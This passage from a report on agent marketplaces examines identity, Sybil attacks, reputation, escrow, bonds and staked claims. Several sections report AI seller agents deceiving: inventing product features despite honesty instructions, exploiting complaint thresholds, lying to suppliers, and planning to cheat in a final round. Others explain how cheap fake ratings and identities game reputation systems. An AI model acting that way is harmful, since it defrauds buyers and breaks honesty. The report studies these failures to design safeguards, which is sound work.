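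Web standards are less complete. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines, and rated only one, the combination of SPIFFE and WIMSE, as ready for production. These give running software short-lived certificates but do not define what the software may do. OAuth 2.0 works well when authority is handed over once, but not when it is passed along a chain. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, would combine existing standards for agents, but its security sections are unfinished. The European Union's digital identity wallets are designed for citizens, not agents.

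The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans a demonstration project but has not yet produced a standard that a marketplace could adopt.

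Blockchain registries, by contrast, let anyone register without approval. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on them, covering ERC-8004 on three blockchains from its launch in January to mid-May. In that time 173,473 agents registered. Most were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. A single transaction on Ethereum registered 182 agents.

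Bulk registration can be innocent. One platform registered 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. However, every ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer cannot assume that the party who earned an agent's record still controls its identity.

### Why fake accounts are hard to rule out

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities. Douceur (2002) argued in *The Sybil Attack* that an open network cannot prevent such attacks unless a central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party.

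A computer can observe nothing about strangers on a network except their messages, so two strangers can prove they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone. For example, a marketplace could make every new account solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute. But a deployer with 1,000 times as much computing power could open 1,000 accounts. The marketplace would also have to test everyone at the same time, or a single computer could solve the puzzles one after another and open any number of accounts.

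Asking existing members to vouch for new ones does not stop a cheat from opening many accounts. If a new account needs five members to vouch for it, a cheat who already has five accounts can admit an unlimited number of others. Honest members can also be fooled if they test newcomers at different times. If there are 100 honest members, a cheat with one weak computer can show a different identity to each group of five, get all five to vouch for it, and end up with 20 accounts.

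Many systems that appear to work without a central authority rely on one indirectly. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified its members by their internet addresses, which made it dependent on the body that allocates them. A change in how addresses worked could therefore have broken the network's defences even if the network itself stayed the same. A marketplace that allows one account per phone number depends on telephone companies in the same way.

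Douceur's result is about whether false identities are possible, but an operator may only need to make them unprofitable. In the running example at p = 0.1, fake accounts become unprofitable once each replacement costs more than $150. The operator could impose this cost by requiring a deposit.

The ERC-8004 registry lets clients rate agents. Its only safeguard is that an agent's owner or authorised operator cannot rate it, and the owner can get around this by opening a new wallet, which costs almost nothing. Xiong and colleagues traced the first account to put money into each reviewer's wallet and found that 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base shared a funding source with other reviewers. This does not prove fraud, since a company that pays its customers' start-up costs would leave the same trace. But the largest groups with a shared source also repeated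 the same scores and tags across many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per principal (the party behind the accounts) instead of per address. They suggest grouping reviewers by funding source or attested identity. However, a careful cheat can fund wallets from separate sources, and someone must vouch for an attested identity, which again requires Douceur's central authority.

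### Agent Bazaar

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tests how AI agents cope in two simulated markets, one of which has a seller with many identities. In the other, "The Crash", the danger is a price war, and nobody lies. Five firms with $500 each sell the same good for a year. Each firm pays $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. Customers look at one, three or five firms and buy from the cheapest.

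When customers compared three firms, 87% of firms running on Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, and the survivors charged 3.42 times unit cost. With GPT 5.4, 67% went bankrupt and prices ended at 3.69 times cost. All firms running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived and charged 1.94 times cost.

The first protective set-up, the "Stabilizing Firm", is a prompt that instructs an agent never to sell below cost or follow rivals' price cuts, and includes the agent's most successful past decisions. When each customer saw only one firm, giving three of the five firms this prompt kept the bankruptcy rate at 20% or below for all three models. When customers saw three firms, the rate stayed above 80% for Gemini and GPT firms. For GPT, this was a higher rate than with no stabilising firms, though each figure comes from only three runs. When customers could compare all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed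 with every model, even if all five had the prompt.

A group of sellers who all refuse to follow price cuts may also look like a cartel. In the stable markets, prices settled between 1.45 and 2.69 times the unit cost. Overheads explain part of that margin, adding about 33 cents a unit if 30 customers a day buy one unit each. Even with overheads included, buyers at the upper end paid about twice what the goods cost to supply.

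The second market, "The Lemon Market", is directly relevant to identity because one fraudster can control several seller accounts. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and the fraudster controls none, three, six or nine of the seller accounts. All its cars are in poor condition, but it advertises them as better and varies its writing style so that the listings look unrelated. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer, and a car in mint condition sells for at least $42,500, so a buyer who pays the mint price for a poor car loses at least $37,500.

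Buyers see five listings at a time and rate each seller after a purchase. A seller's reputation is the share of positive ratings among its last ten, and new accounts start at 0.8. When a fraudulent account falls below 0.3, the fraudster retires it and opens another at 0.8.

The buyers avoided most of the fraud. With three fraudulent accounts, the fraudster took less than 5% of revenue. With nine, it controlled three quarters of the sellers but took only 10–17%. But bids fell from about ten a round to six, so honest sellers may have lost trade because buyers had become suspicious. Fraudulent accounts had average ratings of 0.4 to 0.5, while honest sellers had nearly perfect scores, but the buyers did not use this difference consistently.

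The "Skeptical Guardian" is a protective prompt that tells the buyer's agent to compare the price, the description and the seller's reputation, and to look for patterns across listings. With six fraudulent accounts and Gemini buyers, it cut the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30% without reducing trade much. Buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

Karten and colleagues then trained a small model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, by reinforcement learning in both markets, making the markets harder as it improved. In The Crash, its stability score rose from 0.39 to 0.62 or 0.64, depending on the training schedule. After training, 68% of the competitors without the stabilising role survived, compared with none before.

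Training made less difference to fraud detection, which rose from 88% to 92%. The trained buyer still bought from the fraudster at a rate of 11%. During training it bought from honest sellers at a rate of only 17–33%, so some of its safety may come from buying less.

The Economic Alignment Score compares models by averaging four measures into a number between 0 and 1. The measures are stability (bankruptcies and price swings), integrity (fraud detection and fraudulent purchases), welfare (the market's survival rate) and profit. The trained model came first of 20 with 0.79, up from 0.47 before training. Size did not predict the score, and Hermes 3, which is 45 times the size of the trained model, scored 0.72. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38.

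The top score shows that training for these markets works better than relying on general ability. It is weaker evidence that the model is ready for real markets, because the researchers tested it in the same markets it trained in, against opponents that never adapted. The average can also hide a weakness to fraud, since a model with no integrity could in principle score 0.75. The simulation tests how well buyers can protect themselves when S is zero, but not how much a lasting ban would add, because it offers no way to ban the person behind the accounts.

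### Privacy, access and the power of issuers

A credential that follows a deployer everywhere lets others record everything the deployer buys and sells. South and colleagues suggest addressing this by issuing separate credentials for separate contexts, such as work and personal life. They also propose linking agents to personhood credentials, which prove that a real, distinct person is behind an account without revealing who that person is.

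In one common design, an issuer checks each person once and gives them a secret. The person's software combines the secret with the marketplace's name to compute a code. The code is always the same in that marketplace, so the marketplace can detect a second account or a return after a ban. Nobody can link a person's codes from two marketplaces. The software also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the code comes from a valid secret without revealing the secret.

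Because of this privacy, a ban no longer follows the cheat to other marketplaces. If the seller's 1,000 future trades are spread evenly over ten marketplaces, a ban from one costs $500 instead of $5,000. That is still enough to deter cheating at p = 0.1, where the expected loss is $50, but not at p = 0.02, where it is $10. Personhood credentials are also issued to people rather than firms, so a company with 500 employees might be able to borrow 500 credentials.

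Identity checks can also shut out small deployers. A $100 check takes the profit from 20 honest trades, and some people lack the documents to pass it. Newcomers are already at a disadvantage because they have no ratings. An operator could limit unverified agents to small trades, but a hundred unverified accounts that each commit one $15 fraud still make $1,500. Large or well-advised cheats may find the checks easier to get around. If the ban applies to a company and a replacement company costs $100, S is $100 and cheating is profitable again at p = 0.1, so the credential has to identify the people who control the company.

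Credential theft is a more immediate problem, because many agents carry access keys or "bearer tokens", which work for whoever holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that deployers often leave these unprotected in configuration files and logs. It recommends using credentials that expire quickly and making senders prove that they hold a private key. Another option is to leave the credential with an intermediary, so that the agent never holds it. These measures protect honest deployers as well as buyers, since a marketplace may ban the owner of a stolen credential for what the thief did.

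Identity checks do little when people willingly hand over their passwords. NIST notes that consumers often do this so that an agent can shop for them, and the shop may then be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for logging in, is in the early stages of developing separate credentials for consumers' agents.

Identity rental is harder to stop than identity theft because the owner cooperates. A lasting ban helps. If each dishonest trade has a 10% chance of leading to a ban, an owner with $5,000 of future profit at stake would want at least $500 per dishonest trade, far more than the cheat earns. But someone who never planned to trade in the marketplace loses nothing from a ban and might rent out their identity for a few dollars. To deter them, the penalty has to affect something else they value, such as their bank account or their access to other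 marketplaces.

Whoever issues credentials can decide who trades. An issuer could refuse a competitor's customers, charge high fees or cancel a credential by mistake. Allowing several issuers limits this power, but a deployer could then obtain an identity from each, so five issuers would give it five chances to cheat. The issuers could prevent this by sharing a check for duplicates, but whoever ran that check would hold much of the power that having several issuers was meant to spread out.

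## Reputation and ratings

When a seller keeps the same identity, buyers can record praise and complaints under one name. Buyers who can see that record tend to choose well-rated sellers or pay them more, so a seller's past conduct affects its future income. A seller that cheats can therefore lose income through bad ratings even if the operator imposes no fine or ban.

Negative comments can affect a seller's income more than positive ones. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two early studies of the auction site eBay in which negative comments lowered selling prices for at least some products, while positive comments had no clear effect.

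### When a good name is worth keeping

Suppose again that an honest trade earns $5 and a dishonest one earns an extra g of $15. Let d be the value today of a dollar the seller expects from its next trade. It is less than 1 because the seller may leave the market before then, or may simply prefer money now. An honest seller's present and future trades are together worth

V = 5 + 5d + 5d² + … = 5 / (1 − d)

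Let V₀ be what the seller's future is worth once it has lost its good name. Cheating today adds g, but with probability p the seller goes into its next trade with V₀ instead of V. Honesty therefore pays when

g < p × d × (V − V₀)

The deterrence condition applies here too, with S now equal to the discounted value of the seller's good name. If a seller without a good name can't trade at all, V₀ is zero. At p = 0.1, honesty is then more profitable than cheating if d is above about 0.968, which means the seller expects to make at least 31 trades. For a seller that expects only 20, a good name is worth $95. Its expected loss from cheating is $9.50, which is less than it gains by cheating. If a seller knows it is making its last trade, its good name has no future value to it.

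### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

V₀ is rarely zero, because a seller with a bad reputation can often start again under a new name. If buyers pay a new account $1 less per trade for its first 100 trades, an established seller that has to start again loses $100. At p = 0.1, the expected loss is $10, which is not enough to offset a gain of $15.

Buyers could demand a bigger discount from newcomers, but honest newcomers would have to give it too. To deter cheating at p = 0.1, the discount would have to exceed $1.50 a trade, or 30% of an honest newcomer's profit. At p = 0.02, a seller's name would have to be worth more than $750 to deter cheating. An honest seller makes only $500 on its first 100 trades, so it would have to start by selling at a loss.

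The discount deters cheating even less than these figures indicate, because only a seller that has finished its first 100 trades loses the full $100. A seller that loses its name after ten trades has to repeat only ten discounted trades, at a cost of $10. A seller that cheats every time will lose its name about once every ten trades, so it always sells at the newcomer's discount, but it still earns $19 a trade. A fee or deposit paid before the first trade would not have this weakness.

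Friedman and Resnick prove that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when anyone can take a new name for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Some players leave after every round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history of every name, but a player with a new name looks the same as a newcomer.

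If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the last round, and nearly everyone cooperates. This fails if new names are free, because a cheater can return as a newcomer. The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether if anyone cheats once. But then one malicious player, or one person who hits the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody.

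Having newcomers "pay their dues" works. They cooperate with established players who sometimes cheat them, which gives established players a reason to keep their names. These dues waste about 5% of what full cooperation would produce if 10% of players leave each round, and about 11% if 20% leave. Friedman and Resnick show that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no other stable set of strategies does noticeably better.

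In real markets, traders without a reputation have had to accept worse terms. New eBay sellers accepted lower prices, and new buyers waited for their cheques to clear before sellers sent the goods. Among people trading cards for the game Magic, those without a reputation had to send their cards first.

An explicit entry fee is less wasteful in principle, because someone receives the money. But a fee large enough to deter rich cheats may also keep out honest traders who are poor. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one irreplaceable pseudonym per market, which is the idea behind today's personhood credentials.

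### Building a name in order to spend it

So far the gain from cheating has stayed at $15, but a good reputation also attracts larger orders. Suppose an established seller's reputation is worth $5,000. The seller takes payment for 40 phones at $200 each and ships none of them. Every buyer complains, so p is 1, but the seller has made about $7,800 more on these orders than it would have by trading honestly, which exceeds the value of its reputation. If the buyers can't get their money back, the fraud is profitable despite being detected.

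Many rating systems count all trades equally, whatever their value. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) found that most of the models it reviewed ignored the size of a transaction. Under such a system, a seller can earn a good rating by selling $2 cables honestly, then use that rating to cheat people who buy phones.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent with a replaceable identity. In each period, the agent can trade honestly or steal from its customers and start again with almost no reputation. Its reputation consists of its average score and the depth of its record, both of which attract business. In the paper's main numerical example, honest trade earns 6% of the money the agent handles, theft takes 70%, and restarting costs 5% of the largest volume an agent can reach.

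Whether a better reputation makes theft more or less tempting depends on how much the agent values future income. If it values next period's income at 90% of today's, a permanent 6% fee is worth 60 cents for every dollar it now handles. Theft yields 70 cents per dollar, so the temptation grows with the amount the agent handles, and only the fixed cost of restarting keeps small agents honest. Under the paper's formula for reputations that change very slowly, agents handling less than about 45% of the maximum volume stay honest and larger ones steal. If the agent values next period's income at 95% of today's, the fee is worth $1.20 per dollar handled and no agent steals.

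Gatta and colleagues also find that forcing an agent that steals to start again under a new name generally deters theft more than letting it keep the old name with a lower score. Starting again takes away the agent's long record, even though new names are usually a way to escape punishment. On a five-star scale, for example, a single one-star rating lowers the average of a seller with 1,000 perfect ratings only to 4.996. An operator that has proved a serious fraud should therefore not rely on the lower average to punish it.

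The paper tested no AI agents. In its model, theft always damages the agent's reputation, so it leaves out the extra temptation to steal when theft might go undetected. But its customers also respond to reputation by a fixed formula. Real buyers might grow cautious and split large orders, which would reduce what a trusted seller could steal.

### Penalties when nobody knows the truth

Marketplace operators usually have to rely on complaints to detect lies, and some complaints are mistaken. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for this situation in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. They tested it in simulated marketplaces using the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, where AI agents wrote listings in competition with sellers of similar goods. Each agent saw only some of its product's true features. The researchers had the full list and could count the features an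 agent invented, but the penalty was based only on complaints.

In a test of four models, all from 2025 or earlier, 63–80% of the features the agents added were false, even with an instruction to be honest. Rewording the instruction did not reliably help. The most effective wording was a warning that lying would damage the seller's reputation, but it substantially reduced lying in only two of the models.

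The rule reduces a seller's reputation by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. In the experiments it was about 7.5%, so a seller with complaints from 5% of buyers lost nothing, while one with complaints from 20% paid for the excess of 12.5 percentage points. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the same excess cost a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as a seller with no reputation. Its purpose is to offset a lower p, on the theory that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully. The operator has to assume the size of this effect, because complaints alone don't reveal it.

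Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89–96% under the other penalties. The rule also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models.

But the penalty alone barely changed what the agents wrote. They became much more honest only when the researchers also followed each fall in an agent's score with a note telling it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. When the agent kept the note in memory, the share of false additions fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others.

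Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since the agents lied when there was no penalty and stopped when lying lost them sales. But the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the note. Agents that faced no penalty never received the note, and a different version, shown every round, made agents honest even without a penalty. A deployer who profits from lies has no reason to add such a note, so in a real marketplace the penalty might work mainly through selection, by taking sales from agents that keep lying.

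A careful liar could invent just enough to stay below the threshold. Yang and colleagues calculate that this would mislead about 2% of buyers under their standard assumptions, and 12.5% if a fifth of satisfied buyers complained by mistake. When the researchers told the AI agents to exploit the threshold, the agents lied far too much to stay below it and lost their reputations, but still misled 24–35% of buyers. The rule fails when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones.

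### A reputation that nobody can sell

A seller who can't profit by using a good reputation to commit fraud may sell it to someone who can. The ERC-8004 registry allows this because its identity tokens are transferable. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a blockchain economy in which agents cannot buy, trade or transfer reputation. Each agent answers to a registered human owner and starts with a score of 0.5. After every job, the agent's new score is a weighted average of its old score and its performance on that job.

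The ban covers only official transfers, so an owner could still hand over the agent's private key or sell the company that controls the agent.

The averaging may also penalize failure too lightly. Suppose the old score makes up 90% of the new one, and an agent with a score of 0.9 fails one job completely. Its score falls to 0.81. Pay in AgentCity ranges from 75% to 125% of a job's base reward, depending on reputation, so the agent's next job pays about 4% less. If it then performs as usual, it loses less than half of one base reward in total over all later jobs. The design therefore also relies on agents forfeiting deposits and finding it harder to win work with a poor score.

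None of this has been seriously tested. Ruan and Zhang ran a pilot with five agents and simplified stand-ins for the blockchain contracts. Their planned 200-agent experiment was still in progress when they published in April 2026, and they present all their claims as hypotheses.

### Buying and faking ratings

A seller can also buy a good rating directly. Friedman and Resnick describe an eBay seller who, after an order went wrong, sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. Fear of retaliation distorts ratings too. Many eBay users hesitated to criticise a trading partner who could criticise them back, and the site's founder had to urge them to speak up. One remedy is to publish both ratings at the same time.

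On ERC-8004, faking ratings is cheaper than bribery. Xiong and colleagues found that fabricating or destroying a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. When they removed ratings from reviewers who appeared to be coordinated fake accounts, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no ratings left.

The registry makes the problem worse by accepting almost any number as a rating and taking a simple average. Its most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Limiting ratings to a fixed scale would prevent this, but the scores of agents with few ratings could still be manipulated. Agents had between two and seven ratings on average, depending on the blockchain. According to *AgentValve* (2026), one top rating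 was enough to lift the median rated agent above 90, a plausible cut-off for trusting it.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces reviews with records of payments. Suppose Ana has paid a translation service $40, and Ben has paid the same service $10 and an image service $30. The image service then has $10 of credit with Ana, the smallest of the three payments. A fraudster can invent any number of customers to pay the fraudster's own service, but those payments earn it credit with Ana only if the fake customers also spend real money at a business she already uses.

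One study simulated attacks on the records of about 24 million payments that agents made over 90 days. With the best version of the study's method, a fraudulent seller had to spend $8,259 to rank first for all 813 test buyers, or 20% of what those buyers had spent. A standard method that counts shared customers cost only $358 to manipulate and was about as good at predicting where buyers would go next.

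Smaller attacks were much cheaper. Getting into every buyer's top 25 cost $554. Ranking first for the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, cost $291, so an attacker who defrauded that buyer of more than $291 would profit. The security proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the fraudulent seller, so it doesn't cover a seller that builds a real reputation before cheating. New sellers get no rating until someone buys from them.

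### What a rating misses

Payments and star ratings reflect whether customers were content, which is different from whether the seller was honest. A buyer who pays extra for "organic" cotton may never learn that it was ordinary cotton, and may leave five stars for fast delivery. The p in the deterrence condition is then close to zero, however many buyers leave reviews.

Other defects appear too late for ratings to deter dishonesty. Suppose a worn phone battery fails only after the seller has made another 50 sales. By the first complaint, the seller has made an extra $750 from dishonesty, far more than the $100 it would lose by abandoning its name. Holding back part of the payment would help more than a faster rating system.

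When agents write the reviews, there are more ratings, but they are not necessarily more informative. Xiong and colleagues counted 29,444 ratings on BNB Smart Chain from only 76 reviewers. Agents also use different scales. Ethereum ratings labeled "review" had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, apparently because some reviewers used five stars and others used percentages. A buyer's agent also cannot report a lie it has not noticed. In Yang and colleagues' tests, AI buyers chose a listing with invented features over an honest one for the same product at least 80% of the time.

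An agent may keep a good rating after the behavior that earned it has changed. An ERC-8004 agent's owner can replace the file describing its services while keeping the same identity and ratings. Changing the agent's model can matter even more. In Andon Labs' vending tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was not seen lying to suppliers, but its successor, GPT-6 Sol, was. A seller that upgraded from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol would keep the ratings it had earned with the earlier model.

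An operator could restart an agent's ratings whenever its model changes. In the running example, an honest seller that updated its model four times a year would then pay up to $400 a year in newcomer discounts. A dishonest seller could avoid the restart by not reporting the change.

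## Bonds, escrow and staked claims

Money deposited before a trade is at risk from a seller's first trade to its last, unlike a reputation. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the goods or work arrive. A bond is the seller's own money, which it loses if it misbehaves. A staked claim is a specific statement backed by a deposit, such as "this battery is new".

| | Who deposits | What triggers forfeiture | Who decides | Who receives the money |
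|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Buyer | Non-delivery or rejected work | Buyer or a named evaluator | Buyer, as a refund |
| Bond | Seller | Proven misconduct | Operator, arbitrator or panel | Buyer, challenger or operator |
| Staked claim | Seller | A false statement | Judge or jury, after a challenge | Buyer, less a fee |

### Escrow

Escrow is most useful against sellers who deliver nothing. The well-rated seller who took payment for 40 phones and shipped none would have made no money if the payments had been held in escrow.

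Escrow does much less about hidden defects. Suppose 10% of buyers notice a worn battery before releasing the payment and send the phone back. The dishonest seller loses its $20 profit on one trade in ten but still averages $18 per trade, compared with $5 for an honest trade.

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for escrow between agents on a blockchain:

1. The client describes a job, sets a deadline and names a provider to do the work and an evaluator to judge it.
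2. Once they have agreed a price, the client pays it into a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the money.
3. The provider submits the work.
4. If the evaluator approves, the contract pays the provider. If the evaluator rejects the work or the deadline passes, the client gets a refund.

The client cannot withdraw its money while the provider is working. But the standard lets a client name itself as evaluator, so the client could take the work and then reject it. An independent evaluator can also harm the provider by doing nothing until the deadline. In the sample code, evaluators earn a fee only when they approve a job, which gives them a reason to approve bad work. The evaluator's decision cannot be appealed. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can decide as it likes, and suggest relying on reputation or staking for valuable jobs.

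Some jobs need no evaluator's judgement because a cryptographic proof can show that the work is complete. *The Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of one agent hiring another to run a computation, under a contract that checks the proof and pays automatically. This method wouldn't work for a phone battery because nobody can supply such a proof for one.

### How large a bond must be

Let B be the bond and L everything else the seller loses if it is caught. Honesty pays when g < p × (B + L), so the bond must satisfy

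B > g/p − L

In the running example, g/p is $150 when p = 0.1. If losing its reputation would cost the seller $100, the bond must exceed $50. A newcomer has no reputation to lose, so its bond must exceed $150.

The bond grows quickly as detection worsens. At p = 0.05, the established seller needs $200, four times as much as before, and at p = 0.02 it needs $650. At p = 0.3, the threat to its reputation is enough, and it needs no bond.

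These figures assume one trade at a time. Suppose a seller has posted a single $60 bond for its whole account and has 40 trades open. If it cheats on all of them, it gains $600. Even if the operator is certain to catch it, the seller loses only the $60 bond and its $100 name, for a net gain of $440. The operator therefore has to increase the bond with the volume of open trades. A separate $60 bond for each trade would still be too small, because the seller can lose its name only once. As the number of open trades grows, the bond needed for each one approaches the full $150.

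### Staked claims with human buyers

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment on staked claims, with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. They report in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* that staking limited deceptive strategies. Their working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

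The researchers randomly assigned 125 people to a market with ratings only and 125 to one where sellers could also stake their claims. Each person played up to seven rounds as a buyer, facing seven sellers that all advertised their products as high quality. The sellers were programs with fixed strategies. One always cheated, one was always honest and staked every claim, and one, nicknamed the "politician", sold good products for two rounds and then switched to bad ones. A seller could change its brand for free to escape a bad rating.

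In the game's currency, a good product cost 6 to make and was worth 14 to the buyer. A bad one cost 2 and was worth 6. Both sold for 10, or 12 with a staked claim. A buyer who received a bad product with a staked claim could pay a small fee to challenge it and collect 8 from the seller.

An honest seller made 6 on a staked product, while a seller that staked a false claim and lost the challenge made 2. A seller that cheated without staking made 8 if somebody bought the product. Staking could therefore discourage cheating only if buyers avoided unstaked products.

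To a large extent they did. The paper's estimates imply that sellers with no net ratings sold an average of 0.49 units a round with a staked claim and 0.19 without, compared with 0.37 in the ratings-only market. Staked sellers made their first sale in about round 3, compared with round 5 in the ratings-only market and between rounds 6 and 7 for sellers that did not stake. Staked sellers thus gained partly by taking sales from the others, including any honest ones that didn't stake.

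*Truth Warrants* describes a staked claim as nearly twice as effective as reputation at increasing sales. That figure compares the staking label with a single extra positive rating, so two more good ratings would increase a seller's sales by about as much.

The effect on deception is less well documented. The working paper reports fewer false claims in the market with staking but gives no figure, and a note left in the text says the result "needs statistical testing".

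With staking, buyers bought 11.4% fewer products and gained less overall, mainly because staked products cost 20% more and buyers' budgets had not increased. A buyer gained 2 from a staked product and 4 from an honestly advertised unstaked one, but lost 4 on a misrepresented one. A staked product is therefore the better choice only if more than a quarter of unstaked products are misrepresented. Some buyers also wasted money by challenging true claims in the hope of a payout.

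The surcharge was a design choice, and competition between honest sellers might reduce it. A more serious limitation is that the researchers replaced the planned jury with an "oracle" that always had the correct answer, so the experiment shows how buyers respond to staked claims when the judge never makes a mistake.

It is unclear how much of this applies to markets run by agents. The buyers in the experiment were people, and their willingness to pay extra for certainty is weak evidence of what a shopping agent would do. An agent could also challenge every purchase if challenges were cheap. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) compared people and AI models in markets for expert services, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Markets with people on both sides were generally more efficient, because customers trusted experts more and experts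 cared more about their customers. If agents bring less goodwill to a trade, deposits may matter more in their markets than in human ones.

### Staked claims between AI agents

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested staking with ten seller agents and ten buyer agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, over ten rounds of trading. A seller made $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. To stake a claim that a product was high-quality, a seller had to deposit $8. By the bond formula, with g at $2 and nothing else to lose, that deposit is enough to deter false staked claims if buyers successfully challenge more than a quarter of them.

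| Average over five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and staked claims |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Deceptive sales fell from 13% to 3% of the total. Staking also seemed to help at the end of the game, when ratings no longer matter. In the ratings-only market, the researchers found through questioning that every seller planned to exploit the final round. With staking, the supply of good products held up to the end.

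But the threat of losing a deposit may not explain the improvement. The buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, staked or not. A seller could have ignored staking and made $54 a round by selling nine bad products as good ones, compared with $16 for selling four honestly advertised high-quality products. Most sellers in both markets passed up the extra profit.

GPT-4o may have been responding more to the description of the rules than to the payoffs. In another test, Lei and colleagues let the sellers exchange messages and put them under financial pressure. Deceptive sales in the ratings-only market fell from 45.8 a run to between 7 and 10, a larger drop than staking had produced. Adding staking cut them to zero when the pressure came from platform fees and to one when it came from debt, but made little difference in a price war, with 8.0 deceptive sales against 9.8.

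The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o deceives less when staking is available, but weaker evidence that staking would survive selection pressure, because the most profitable strategy was to lie without a stake. Market participants who copy the top earners would eventually adopt it. AEI, a US think tank, similarly argues that voluntary guarantees in public debate do not remove false statements that nobody has guaranteed.

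An operator could require a deposit for every claim, but sellers might then make their claims vaguer. *Toolflation* (2026) examines AI sellers that write descriptions of data tools. One of its AI judges counts a claim only if the description names a specific type of data, so "complete data" does not count. With four of the five seller models, such blanket claims became rarer because the sellers named specific data instead. If every specific claim required a deposit, sellers would have a reason to make blanket claims instead. A marketplace could prevent this by requiring sellers to fill in a form with specific details, such as the capacity and age of a phone's battery.

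### False complaints and bad judges

Every deposit scheme needs a way to settle disputes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes the following procedure:

1. The agent doing the work deposits a stake before it starts.
2. The client has a fixed period in which to challenge the result, and must post a matching bond to do so. Without a challenge, the work counts as successful.
3. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on it.
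4. The smart contract releases or forfeits the agent's stake according to the ruling.
5. If an error comes to light after the period has ended, the agent keeps its stake but its reputation score falls.

Making the client post a bond discourages false complaints. Suppose a phone buyer who wins a dispute receives the seller's $60 bond. If the buyer risks only $5 by complaining, a false complaint is profitable whenever the judge wrongly upholds more than 8% of them. If the buyer risks $60, a false complaint is profitable only if the judge wrongly upholds more than half of them.

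But an honest buyer then also needs a better than even chance of winning, so buyers will stop reporting defects that are hard to prove. If this halves p to 0.05, the seller's bond has to rise from just over $50 to more than $200. If buyers have to match the larger bond, even fewer will complain.

Who receives the money also matters. A buyer who receives only a refund has less reason to lie, but also less reason to bother complaining. If the operator keeps forfeited bonds, it profits from finding sellers guilty.

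Judges can also take bribes. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8183*, one team proposes that evaluators post stakes of their own and that a partly random draw assigns them to jobs, so that clients can't choose a friendly one. The team notes that an evaluator must stand to lose more than it could gain from corruption. Because corrupt rulings often go undetected, the stake must be much larger than the likely bribe. A seller that would lose $160 if found guilty might pay up to $160 for a favourable ruling. If one corrupt ruling in ten comes to light, the evaluator's stake has to exceed $1,600. Someone also has to decide whether an evaluator was corrupt and should lose its stake.

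Evaluators with larger stakes are more likely to be drawn, which makes it expensive to flood the system with fake evaluators but favours the rich. A party with 30% of all stakes would control 30% of rulings if a single evaluator decided each case, and 16% if panels of five decided by majority.

Disputes are easiest to settle when anyone can repeat the work. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, the builders of AgentChain describe how it handles a disputed computation. The worker deposits collateral and publishes a result, which anyone may challenge. The two sides compare their calculations section by section until they find the step on which they disagree, which takes 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps. The system checks only that step, and the winner collects both deposits.

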